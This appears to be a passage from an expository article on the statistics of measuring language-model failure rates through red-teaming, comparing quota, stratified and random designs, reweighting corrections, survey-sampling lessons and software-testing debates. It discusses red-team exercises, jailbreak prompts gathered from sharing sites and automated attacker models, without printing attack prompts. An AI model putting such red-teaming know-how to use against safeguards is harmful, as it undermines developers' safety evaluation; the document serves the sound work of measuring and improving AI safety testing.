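The skilled testers in the earlier example write adversarial prompts that cause failures 40% of the time instead of 20%. With their prompts, the weighted estimate averages 0.594%, while the true rate is 0.394%. This bias of 0.2 percentage points is almost twice the standard error. No matter how large the test, its estimate would be no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of about 980 prompts.

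The raw failure rate with the red team's original mix was 24.6%. Quotas with correct weights still remove more than 99% of the bias in that rate, and the resulting estimate of 0.594% would be close enough for some decisions. But the testers can't tell from their own results how much error remains.

A small bias in how testers choose prompts for a large group can affect the estimate as much as a large bias in a small group. If testers asked to write routine prompts choose slightly awkward ones that fail 0.3% of the time instead of 0.1%, they add 0.19 percentage points to the estimate. Doubling the failure rate of the adversarial prompts would add only slightly more, and the bias in the routine prompts would be much harder to notice.

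Narrower categories leave red-teamers less to choose, but they don't fully determine the prompt. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes automated red-teamers that take on personas, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. It compares two successful attacks that share a risk category (sexual content) and a style (misspelling). The prompts still differed according to persona.

### Assigning instructions at random: STAR

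An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how far organisers can take control of human testers. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had a computer write the instructions for each conversation by filling a template with random values. It could specify:

- a rule from the company's content policy that the model should be made to break;
- how adversarial to be: low, medium or high;
- a kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information;
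- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target, such as Black women.

The testers chose their own topics and wording. In January 2024, 225 of them held 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each, with one of the company's models. The researchers paid them by time, so they had no reason to rush.

To check coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared a random selection of these conversations with three other collections: Anthropic's crowdworker attacks from 2022, a public contest at DEF CON in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. They grouped all the conversations by similarity into 20 clusters. Their counts give these shares:

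| Collection | Conversations | In its three largest clusters | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 3,976 | 56% | Gender and race bias (25%) |
| Anthropic | 3,767 | 52% | Help with malicious acts (21%) |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | 43% | Refusals and AI training (18%) |
| Flagged by users | 3,165 | 55% | Advice and recommendations (30%) |

STAR's conversations were no more spread out than those from Anthropic's and DEF CON's open-ended exercises. They were concentrated in the areas its instructions specified, mainly bias, racism and medical topics, whereas the open-ended exercises clustered in areas their organisers hadn't particularly intended. STAR concludes that structured instructions give more control without more clustering. The counts support this fairly well for Anthropic's data and less well for DEF CON's. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of the instructions,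 because the collections came from different testers, models and years.

Within its intended area, STAR spread attacks evenly across race and gender groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants for those groups. Coverage outside that area was thin. Advice and recommendations, image analysis, and software together made up 44% of the conversations users had flagged but only 1.3% of STAR's. The researchers suggest the testing setup may explain part of the mismatch, since testers couldn't, for example, upload documents.

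Random assignment did allow a comparison between targeted groups that quotas support poorly. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, and its tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a combination of race and gender was not just the sum of its tendencies for each separately. Differences in testers' skill are unlikely to explain these results, because the testers didn't pick their targets. Testers who belonged to the targeted group also did about as well as those who didn't, breaking the assigned rule in 26% of conversations compared with 29%.

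STAR therefore falls between a quota sample and a stratified one. The organisers know how likely each instruction was to be issued, but not how likely a tester was to respond to it with a given prompt. Tighter instructions would narrow testers' choice of prompts, but Weidinger and colleagues limited them to five parameters because people can only keep so much in mind. They also warn that experts may find it harder to use their knowledge under such constraints.

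Later researchers applied the same idea to automated attackers, as in the personas above. Feffer and colleagues used simulations to study the instructions themselves, and they call an attack success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists testers' instructions and the make-up of the team among the things that can significantly change results, including which risks a test covers.

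### A proportional sample of a benchmark

A stratified sample with random draws and known shares can still estimate the failure rate for the wrong population. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) tested four older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, with harmful questions from the public benchmark SALAD-Bench. For each kind of attack, they sampled 200 questions and matched the shares of six harm categories to those in the benchmark. If they also drew at random within each category, this is a stratified sample, but its failure rate estimates only the rate on the benchmark's roughly 21,000 questions.

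However, the benchmark's own category shares reflect how its developers built it. In *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) aimed for a large and "balanced" collection. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on harmful examples wrote 15,433 of the 21,318 questions, category by category. The rest came from existing datasets, including 659 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The developers gave each of 66 narrow categories at least 200 questions, and this minimum alone accounts for 13,200 of the total. A broad category is therefore large in SALAD-Bench mostly because its developers divided it into many narrow ones, rather than because people often ask for such things.

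Downey-Webb and colleagues also did not randomly sample the attacks they added to the questions. They took the human-written ones from Reddit and a jailbreak-sharing site, and one of their criteria was that users there had reported success with them. The result combines a representative sample of the benchmark's questions with attacks that people had picked because they worked.

Downey-Webb and colleagues compared categories using only seven prompts in each. They report that GPT-4 failed on 21.42% of malicious-use prompts and call this a critical concern. All their category rates are multiples of 1 in 28, as expected from seven prompts under four attacks, so the figure appears to rest on six failures. Even if the 28 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 40%.

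### When nobody knows the shares

Changing the category weights can change the overall failure rate even when every category's rate stays the same. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on prompts from three benchmarks, models given a standard form of safety training responded harmfully to 29.7% of prompts in categories that were rare in their training data and 16.5% of prompts in the others. The rare categories made up 38.6% of the test prompts but 14.0% of the training prompts. Weighting by the test shares gives an overall rate of about 22%, and weighting by the training shares gives about 18%, but neither set of shares describes what users send.

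A developer with access to logs can estimate each group's share of requests with little effort, because this requires sorting requests but not judging responses. In the three-group example, a random sample of 10,000 requests would put the adversarial share at 1%, give or take 0.1 points. If nothing else varies, that uncertainty adds only about 0.02 points to the standard error of the overall rate.

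Outsiders can give a range instead. If sensitive prompts are 5% of use and adversarial ones are between 0.5% and 2%, the three groups' failure rates imply an overall rate between 0.29% and 0.59%. If the shares are unknown, the overall rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest group rates, here 0.1% and 20%.

### Disputed categories

People also disagree about which category a prompt belongs in. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes combining three benchmarks under AILuminate's categories. The researchers left out three categories, made cybercrime its own category because one benchmark had so many prompts about it, and left nine prompts uncategorized. None of the three benchmarks had prompts on privacy or on suicide and self-harm, a gap that weighting can't correct, so the researchers wrote 30 prompts themselves.

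A stratified sample can give an unbiased overall estimate even when some prompts are misclassified, as long as one rule puts every prompt in exactly one group and the tester uses that rule both to measure each group's share of use and to draw prompts from it. Suppose a classifier finds all the adversarial requests but also wrongly flags 1% of routine ones. The flagged group grows from 1% to 1.94% of use, and its failure rate falls from 20% to about 10.4%. The overall estimate still averages 0.394% because the lower failure rate offsets the larger share, though the flagged group's failure rate no longer describes adversarial requests alone.

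A quota design lacks this protection. Testers asked for adversarial prompts will write genuine ones, which fail 20% of the time even if the testers are no more skilled than real attackers. Applying that rate to the classifier's share of 1.94% raises the overall estimate to 0.58%, almost 50% too high, even though the 20% and the 1.94% are each correct.

Disagreement over what counts as harmful has a similar effect on benchmarks. In the data from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 4.4% of the test prompts fell into an "other / not clearly harmful" category, and models gave responses judged harmful to 51.8% of them. Those prompts account for about a tenth of the overall rate. A reader who thinks the models were right to answer them can exclude them only because the paper lists the category separately.

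### Rates by category, without a total

When the shares are unknown or depend on the reader's purpose, a developer can report a failure rate for each category and leave out the total. OpenAI did this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which tests safer ways to answer sensitive requests. More than half of the safety-related prompts concerned illicit activity, so an overall rate would mostly have reflected that category.

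Estimating each group's own failure rate calls for a different allocation. Neyman's rule gives the adversarial group 147 of the 1,500 prompts, which is enough for estimating the overall rate but leaves a standard error of 3.3 points on the group's own 20% failure rate. The red team's 900 prompts would reduce that to 1.3 points if they had been selected at random. Large equal samples, like AILuminate's 1,000 per category, make sense when each category's own rate matters.

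Without a total, a comparison may also have no single winner. In the results from Downey-Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 failed less often than GPT-3.5 on socioeconomic harms and human autonomy, equally often on three other categories, and much more often on malicious use. If the other five categories have equal weights, GPT-4 has the higher overall failure rate when malicious use makes up more than about 12% of the total, and the lower rate when it makes up less. The samples are far too small to settle which model was safer, but even with larger ones the answer would depend on the expected share of malicious use in a deployment.

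## Can results from freely chosen prompts be corrected afterwards?

Survey statisticians have several methods for correcting results from samples of volunteers, and a developer could try them on existing results from freely chosen prompts instead of running a new test. All of these methods assume that, among prompts with the same recorded features, testers' choices are unrelated to failure, but good red-teamers tend to choose the prompts that are more likely to cause failure.

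### Reweighting to known shares

The simplest correction reweights the results so that each group of prompts counts in proportion to its share of the target population, and those shares are the only extra information required. If adversarial prompts make up 60% of a red team's attempts but 1% of actual use, each adversarial attempt gets one-sixtieth of its original weight. Survey researchers call this post-stratification because they apply the groups after collecting the data, whereas in stratified sampling they fix the groups in advance.

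Sometimes a developer knows the share of each topic and of each language, but not of each combination. It can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the topic shares, then the language shares, and repeats the two steps until both match.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group of prompts that nobody tried, and it requires extreme weights for a group that testers rarely tried. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, only 1,550 of 271,588 attempts were in languages other than English. If 40% of real attacks were in other languages, each of those attempts would have to count about 116 times as much as an English one. The estimate from the whole competition would then be about as precise as one from 9,600 equally weighted attempts, even before allowing for the testers' habits.

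*A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence on Probability and Nonprobability* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2020) explains that using such weights assumes the sampled members of each group are roughly equivalent to the members outside the sample. For a red team, this means assuming that the model fails about as often on testers' adversarial prompts as on those that users send.

### Modelling each prompt's chance of being tried

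When an analyst adjusts for many features at once, the groups become too small. Propensity weighting replaces the groups with a statistical model of how likely each prompt was to enter the sample. It needs a reference sample drawn at random from the target population, with the same features recorded.

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 red-team prompts with 1,000 random user prompts and fits a logistic regression that predicts from a prompt's features which sample it came from. If the regression gives odds of 60 to 1 that a short English role-play prompt came from the red team, each such prompt gets a weight of 1/60. These are the weights used in importance sampling, except that the developer has estimated the probabilities instead of setting them. The estimate may be poor. If those odds rest on 120 red-team prompts and only 2 user prompts, two more user prompts would have doubled the weight.

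*Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples* (2026) describes an early version of the method, by Valliant and Dever, which is biased when volunteers make up a large part of the population. This bias is seldom a concern for red teams, because their prompts are a tiny fraction of all traffic. A wrong model of how red-teamers choose prompts is a bigger danger. According to *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026), the method can be sensitive to such an error.

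Survey researchers use this method when the reference survey didn't ask the question they care about. A developer is usually in a better position, because it can run the reference prompts through the system and judge the responses, which gives an unbiased estimate without a model of the testers. The red-team data could still add precision, since 1,000 random requests would contain only about four failures in the earlier three-group example. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), a review of such methods by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes an estimator that combines a random sample with a reweighted volunteer sample and relies more on whichever is more precise. It had a smaller average squared error than the random sample alone. With red-team data, the estimator could rely too much on the testers' prompts,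 because a very large sample looks precise even when it is badly biased.

### Predicting failure from the prompt

An analyst can also model how failure depends on features such as topic, length and technique, instead of modeling how red-teamers chose their prompts. The analyst fits the model to the red-team results, uses it to predict the chance of failure for every prompt in the reference sample, and averages the predictions.

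This method relies heavily on the model's predictions where the red team has little data. In the three-group example, 1,000 red-team attempts include 100 routine prompts, and there is only about a one-in-ten chance that any of those 100 would produce a failure. The prediction for routine prompts, which make up 94% of use, would therefore be based on almost no observed failures. Each kind of failure also needs its own model, whereas the same set of weights can be used for all of them.

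Many statisticians now combine the two models in what they call a doubly robust estimator. If *m*(*x*) is the predicted chance of failure for a prompt with features *x*, and *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

estimate = average of *m*(*x*) over the reference sample + weighted average of *y* − *m*(*x*) over the red-team attempts.

If the predictions average 0.5% on the reference sample, but the weighted red-team results average 0.1 percentage points below their predictions, the estimate is 0.4%. According to *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), the estimate approaches the truth as the samples grow, as long as one of the two models is correct. In simulations, a version based on the Hájek estimator had less bias.

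### Why good red-teamers break the assumption

"Doubly robust" can sound like protection against any mistake, but both models use only the recorded features. Cornesse and colleagues list three conditions for an accurate survey: sampled units must be exchangeable with unsampled ones that share the same measured characteristics, the sample must not exclude any part of the population entirely, and its make-up must match the population or be adjustable to match. Weighting takes care of the last. For red-teaming, the first condition means that

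Pr(failure | features, tried) = Pr(failure | features).

Suppose a log records 500 English role-play prompts about weapons, each around 200 words long. Of all possible prompts like these, half fail 5% of the time and half fail 35% of the time, for an average of 20%. An experienced tester can often sense which wording will cause a failure, and picks from the 35% half three times out of four. The observed failure rate is then 27.5%. Weighting the results can't correct this, because every prompt in the group has the same recorded features and so gets the same weight. A model fitted to the log to predict failure from those features would also estimate 27.5%.

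A tester's skill lies in noticing what isn't in the log, so the assumption becomes less accurate as testers get better. It probably holds best for the least inventive attacks, such as those of the crowdworkers who reused one template and changed a letter each time. Feedback makes the problem worse because a tester who sees a prompt almost work will write variations on it, so the system's responses influence which prompts enter the sample.

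Recording more features helps if they capture what the tester noticed. Testers could write down how likely they think each prompt is to work before they send it, and rate a random sample of users' prompts in the same way. An analyst could then compare testers' and users' prompts that got the same rating. This would take little effort, though testers might rate their own prompts differently from other people's.

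Baker and colleagues recommend showing how far an estimate would move if its assumptions were wrong. In the three-group example, the skilled testers' weighted estimate was 0.594%, while the true rate was 0.394%. If their adversarial prompts might cause failures between half and twice as often as users' adversarial prompts, the overall rate lies between 0.39% and 0.99%. That range includes the true rate only because the guessed limits were good.

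### How well the corrections have worked in surveys

Survey researchers have plenty of experience with these corrections. Kalton attributes the renewed popularity of volunteer samples to the growing cost and imperfections of probability samples, cheap data from the internet, and better methods of adjustment. Researchers can also check the results against official statistics.

Tourangeau and others, cited by Baker and colleagues, summarized eight studies that weighted results from online opt-in panels, whose members had volunteered. Weighting removed at most about three-fifths of the bias. For some variables it increased the bias, occasionally more than doubling it. The remaining bias often shifted an estimate by 20% or more of its value.

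Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared results from more than 30,000 opt-in interviews with 24 benchmarks from federal surveys. Without weights, the average bias was 8.4 percentage points. They tested raking, propensity weighting, matching (which keeps only the respondents who most resemble members of a reference dataset) and combinations of these methods, but none brought the average bias below 6 points.

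The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political variables, such as party and voter registration, to basic demographics removed another 1.4 points of bias on average, while the most complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. On questions about political engagement, the bias fell from 22.3 points to 10.6 with the political variables included, but on personal finance those variables made the estimates slightly worse. Raising the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error under raking from 1.8 points to 0.5, but left the bias at 6.3 points.

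Opt-in samples remained less accurate than randomly recruited ones even with better weighting variables. In 2021 Pew Research Center surveyed three opt-in samples and three panels recruited at random, with about 5,000 people in each, and weighted every sample on 12 variables, including political ones. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) reports an average error of 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. The opt-in samples were accurate on how people had voted in 2020, but overestimated the share receiving food stamps by 16 points. The random panels also made a large error, overestimating turnout by 8 or 9 points. MacInnis also found opt-in samples the least accurate, on 40 benchmark variables, and weighting by demographics did not change this.

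These percentages don't apply directly to red-teaming. In the three-group example, weights remove more than 99% of the bias, but the remaining bias is still about half the true rate. The surveys are a better guide to that remaining bias, and their results are discouraging, because weights didn't remove all the bias even among respondents whose decision to join didn't depend on their answers.

### The vaccination surveys of 2021

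Two large American surveys tracked COVID-19 vaccination in early 2021. One, which Reinhart and Tibshirani defended, was run by the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. The other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, had about 75,000 every two weeks. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared both with the official count of first doses and with an Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people.

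| Survey | Typical responses | Main weighting variables | Overestimate, May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | Age, gender, state | 17 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, party and others | 4.2 |

Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that, when the error was largest, the Facebook survey put adult vaccination at 70% and the official count put it at 53%. In April, by Meng's formula, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were worth fewer than 10 from a simple random sample. Even if the official count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate was at least 14 points too high.

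Variables missing from the weighting explain part of the error. Adults with no education beyond high school were 21% of the weighted Facebook sample but 39% of the population, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. But Household Pulse weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The poll's overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. However, two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure, so a small sample did not guarantee accuracy.

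The Facebook survey's designers had intended it mainly for comparisons over time and between places, but the error affected these too. It grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so vaccination seemed to rise faster than it did. The survey's ranking of states agreed poorly with the official one in March, but much better in May. A developer who compares red-team rates across model versions faces a similar risk if testers' habits change between versions.

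Both large surveys invited people at random, one from Facebook's active users and the other from households with a known phone number or email address. Neither used quotas or let interviewers choose whom to survey, though most people presumably ignored the invitation. When red-teamers choose prompts freely, weights have even more bias to correct.

### Independent replicated assignments

A testing exercise can be designed to show how much its result depends on who did the testing, which weighting can't do. In Deming and Stuart's encyclopedia entry, Stuart suggested splitting a survey of 1,000 families among ten interviewers, each of whom independently interviews 100 families by the same method. This produces ten small samples, and the differences between them show how much the method's results vary. If each interviewer instead completes four separate assignments of 25 families, an analyst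 can also distinguish differences between interviewers from variation within one interviewer's work. The assignments must be allocated to interviewers at random.

A red team could copy this design:

1. Draw 1,000 attack goals at random from a catalogue and divide them at random into 40 packets of 25.
2. Give each of ten testers four packets, again at random, with one attempt per goal. Everyone gets the same model version, instructions, tools and time.
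3. Keep the testers from seeing one another's prompts and results until all have finished.
4. Calculate a success rate for each packet and each tester.

Suppose ten testers each attempt 100 goals and succeed on 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 22 of them. The average success rate is 12%, and the standard deviation across testers is 6.0 points, so the standard error of the average is 6.0/√10, or 1.9 points. The usual formula for 1,000 independent attempts gives only 1.0 points. The 95% confidence interval based on the variation between testers runs from about 7.7% to 16.3%.

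Comparing each tester's packets shows how much of the spread is luck. If one tester's packets have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, luck alone would give averages of four packets a standard deviation of about 3.3. The real differences between testers then have a standard deviation of about 5 points. This estimate may be slightly off, because a tester who discovers a trick in the first packet will use it in the other three.

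It is hard to get people to choose independently. Stuart gave the example of experts choosing goods for a price index, who consult one another and know one another's criteria. Red-teamers who share an office or a chat channel would have the same problem, and their results would agree more closely than if they had chosen their prompts independently.

Even a perfect version measures only variation between testers, so it would not reveal a habit that all ten share, as the wheat observers did. Baker and colleagues also note that replicate samples in general measure only variation, and Stuart wrote that nothing could rescue free selection from the danger of bias.

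### Combining human labels with automatic scores

Recent work on evaluation offers another correction that people could easily mistake for a cure. A language model judges every response cheaply, people carefully label a small random sample of the same responses, and the analyst uses the labels to correct the automatic scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the basic formula, called prediction-powered inference:

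estimate = average automatic score over all responses + average of (human label − automatic score) over the labelled ones.

Suppose an automatic judge flags 15% of 20,000 responses, and people label 500 of them at random. In those 500, the judge flags 80 and people find 60 failures, 56 of which the judge also flagged. The correction is (60 − 80)/500, or −4 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's 15% gives an estimate of 11%. The standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the 500 human labels alone. Adding the automatic scores therefore reduces the standard error about as much as roughly 400 more human labels would.

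The judge's scores can also make the estimate worse when failures are rare. Suppose people find 6 failures in the 500 responses, and the judge flags 16 responses, including 5 of those 6. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the human labels alone, because the judge's 11 false alarms add more variance than its 5 correct flags remove.

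Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how best to use such scores in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three datasets of human preferences between responses and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They hid the human labels and revealed only those each method selected. A simple method did well. It sorts the responses into ten bins by automatic score, labels a random sample from each bin in proportion to the bin's size, and averages the human labels, weighting each bin by its share of the responses. Adding the best fixed correction of the kind above reduced the average squared error by only a further 1% to 5.3%, because the binning had already used most of the information in the scores.

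More elaborate methods had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used early labels to decide which bins needed more labels, and moderated the resulting changes. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preferences. The 95% confidence intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. None of these datasets measured harmful responses, which may be much rarer.

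All these methods estimate the average that people would get if they labelled every response in the pool. If red-teamers chose the prompts, that average is the failure rate on those prompts. In the three-group example, perfect labels for every response would still give 12.6%. The methods can estimate the failure rate in ordinary use if the developer draws the whole pool at random from its traffic.

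Developers could still use freely chosen prompts in such a test by training a score on them to predict failure, then using that score for importance sampling from their traffic. Some of the strategies that Asgari and colleagues compared change their selection probabilities as the test proceeds, and the estimator can correct for this because each probability is known.

### What to log

Every correction depends on records that red teams often don't keep. Cornesse and colleagues note that companies selling online samples often treat their recruitment methods as trade secrets, which can make it impossible to know what a model of selection should include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the things that can significantly change red-team results. A usable log would contain at least the following:

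| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including unsuccessful, abandoned and repeated ones | Gives the denominator |
| A code for each tester | Allows standard errors that reflect differences between testers |
| Order and time of attempts | Shows learning and the spread of templates |
| Instructions, pay and scoring rules | Show what testers had reason to try |
| Retries, linked to their goal | Separate one-shot from best-of-*K* rates |
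| Stopping rule, and why each tester stopped | Shows whether results influenced the number of attempts |
| Which attempts testers submitted, with the judge's verdicts | Reveals selection after the response and allows correction of judge errors |
| Topic, language, technique and length of each prompt | Allow weighting, if someone codes the reference sample the same way |
| Model version, settings, tools and safeguards | Define the system under test |
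| For automated attackers, the probability of each choice | May allow exact weights |

The rule testers follow for when to stop can also bias estimates, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose each attempt at some goal has a 10% chance of success, and many testers each keep trying until they first succeed. Dividing their total successes by their total attempts gives about 10%, but averaging their individual success rates gives about 26%, because a tester who succeeds on the first attempt has a rate of 100%. An analyst who has only the individual rates and doesn't know when the testers stopped can't tell that 26% is too high.

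## When is free choice of prompts the better design?

Free choice is the better design when a developer wants to find and fix failures. Suppose a failure affects one prompt in a million. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, and reaching a 95% chance would take about three million prompts. If an expert has a good guess about the weakness and one in 100 of their attempts works, 300 attempts give the same 95% chance.

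Testers who are compiling a list of failures rather than estimating a rate don't need to draw prompts at random. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks is that red teams can adapt to the system they are testing and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. Testers limited to randomly drawn prompts couldn't follow up a promising lead.

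The attacker's skill matters a great deal when searching for failures. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other systems. On tasks kept out of its training, the model succeeded substantially more often than human red-teamers, although the paper warns that this doesn't make it better than people at everything. A stronger attacker helps a developer find failures, but it complicates tracking a failure rate, because the measured rate rises even though the system hasn't changed.

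Treating a search for failures as a grade can also make the search less useful. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities.

### When a search finds nothing

A failure to break a system can be strong evidence that it is safe if the testers know how often they break unsafe and acceptable systems. Kaur gives an invented example of a team that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold, because an acceptable system is nine times as likely to survive. With a fixed list of prompts on which an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 and an acceptable one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor.

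The team's success rate against acceptable systems matters just as much. If the team would also break 85% of those, its failure to break a system reduces the odds that the system has the weakness by only a third. To measure the 90% success rate against systems with the weakness, the team has to attack a reference model known to have it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate against acceptable systems is even harder to estimate.

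### The dispute over random software testing

Software engineers have argued about the same choice since the 1980s. Many of them used partition testing, in which the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes, each containing inputs the program should treat alike, and tries at least one input from each class. The tester uses knowledge of the program to choose the classes. Random testing uses almost none of this knowledge, and it had a poor reputation.

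Duran and Ntafos compared the two methods in 1984, using a model that Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, restated and extended. A program has *K* classes of input. A random input falls in class *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and inputs in that class fail at a rate *θ*ᵢ. With one test per class, or *K* random tests for a fair comparison, the chance of finding at least one failure is

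partition testing: 1 − Π (1 − *θ*ᵢ)

random testing: 1 − (1 − Σ *p*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ)^*K*.

Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Random testing and partition testing did almost equally well. When Hamlet and Taylor ran the 25-class version, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. In Duran and Ntafos's study, 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be more efficient if each test took less than about three-quarters of the effort of a partition test.

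These simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should. Hamlet and Taylor therefore looked for conditions in which the tester's judgement would help. Making each class more uniform made little difference, but judgement did help when failures were concentrated in classes that random inputs seldom reached. In one experiment with a low overall failure rate, 24 of the 25 classes were hard for random inputs to reach. Partition testing was clearly better if each of those classes had at least a 1% chance that all its inputs would fail, but random testing was significantly better if the chance was 0.1%.

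Hamlet and Taylor (1990) concluded that partition testing, which divides a program's inputs into groups and tests each group, has an advantage over random testing only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that has failed before, that the least experienced programmer wrote, or that makes a designer uneasy. A good red-teamer similarly concentrates on prompts that seem likely to make the model fail.

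If a program handles about 4.6 million inputs drawn from expected use without a failure, the tester can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a million such inputs. One successful test in each of 100 classes of input supports only an upper limit of about 1 in 25 on the failure rate, however well the classes are chosen.

Later work qualified these results. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends partition testing and disputes some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency as incorrect. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic tester who tries exactly one input from every class that could contain an error, and examines how long the analysis behind each test must take before random testing is more efficient.

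### Reliability after the fixes

A testing method can find many failures and still leave users with an unreliable program. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) therefore judged methods by how often a program fails after developers have fixed everything the tests found. They compared debug testing, in which testers look for failures, with operational testing, in which testers draw inputs at random as users would supply them.

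The model divides a program's failures into failure regions, each a set of inputs that a single fix cures. It assumes that testers notice every failure and that each fix removes one whole region without causing new failures. Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that a user's input falls in region *i*, and *d*ᵢ the chance that a debug test does. After *T* tests, the expected failure rate is

debug testing: Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)^*T*

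operational testing: Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^*T*,

because a region survives only if every test misses it.

With a single region, debug testing is better whenever *d* is larger than *q*. If the same budget buys *T*_D debug tests or *T*_R operational ones, and both chances are small, debug testing is better when

*d* × *T*_D > *q* × *T*_R.

By this rule, an expert's guesses can beat random testing even if most of them fail. Suppose an expert makes 200 attempts at the one-in-a-million failure, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Random testing would do as well only if the same budget covered running 200,000 prompts and judging the responses.

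With several regions, the result also depends on which ones the testers find. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers look productive but keep finding failures that hardly any user would meet, so the program barely improves.

In one of their examples, users hit a large failure region 1% of the time and five small ones 0.1% of the time each, for a total failure rate of 1.5%. The developer wants to reduce this to 1% or less, which means fixing either the large region or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. Debug testers aim one test at each region. Their test for the large region has only a 1% chance of hitting it, but they are much better at finding the small ones:

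| Method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, certain to find each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small region | 96.9% | 4.1% |

The debug testers in the last row nearly always find something, yet they reach the target less often than operational testers, who usually find nothing. Debug testing still leaves the program with a slightly lower average failure rate, 1.24% compared with 1.44% for operational testing.

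The better method can change as testing goes on. In another example, users hit one region once in 1,000 inputs and each of 19 others once in 10,000. Debug testers are good at finding the large region but almost never find the others. After 400 tests, debug testing gives a lower expected failure rate than operational testing, 0.23% against 0.25%. Operational testing catches up after about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 its rate is far lower, at 0.07% against 0.19%. Frankl and colleagues see this as a reason to use different methods at different stages.

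For programs that are already very reliable, they consider debug testing the only method that might improve them further, because operational tests would almost never fail. But debug testing can't show how reliable the programs have become, and showing that by operational testing would take an infeasible number of tests. Asgari and colleagues found a similar trade-off in experiments on classifiers, where the strategies that found the most failures gave poor estimates of accuracy.

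The model fits AI systems only roughly. Developers fix these systems by retraining them or adding a filter, which may prevent failures on some wordings of a request but not others, or cause new failures elsewhere. The model also weights failures only by how often users encounter them, not by how much harm they do. Frankl and colleagues note that the same analysis could be applied separately to each level of severity, which would partly address this problem.

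### Do red-teamers stand in for attackers?

One argument for free choice is that expert red-teamers already sample the right population of prompts, because attackers choose their prompts freely too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes the aim of red-teaming as "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems". If testers' prompts had the same distribution as attackers' prompts, the covariance formula would give zero bias for the failure rate under attack.

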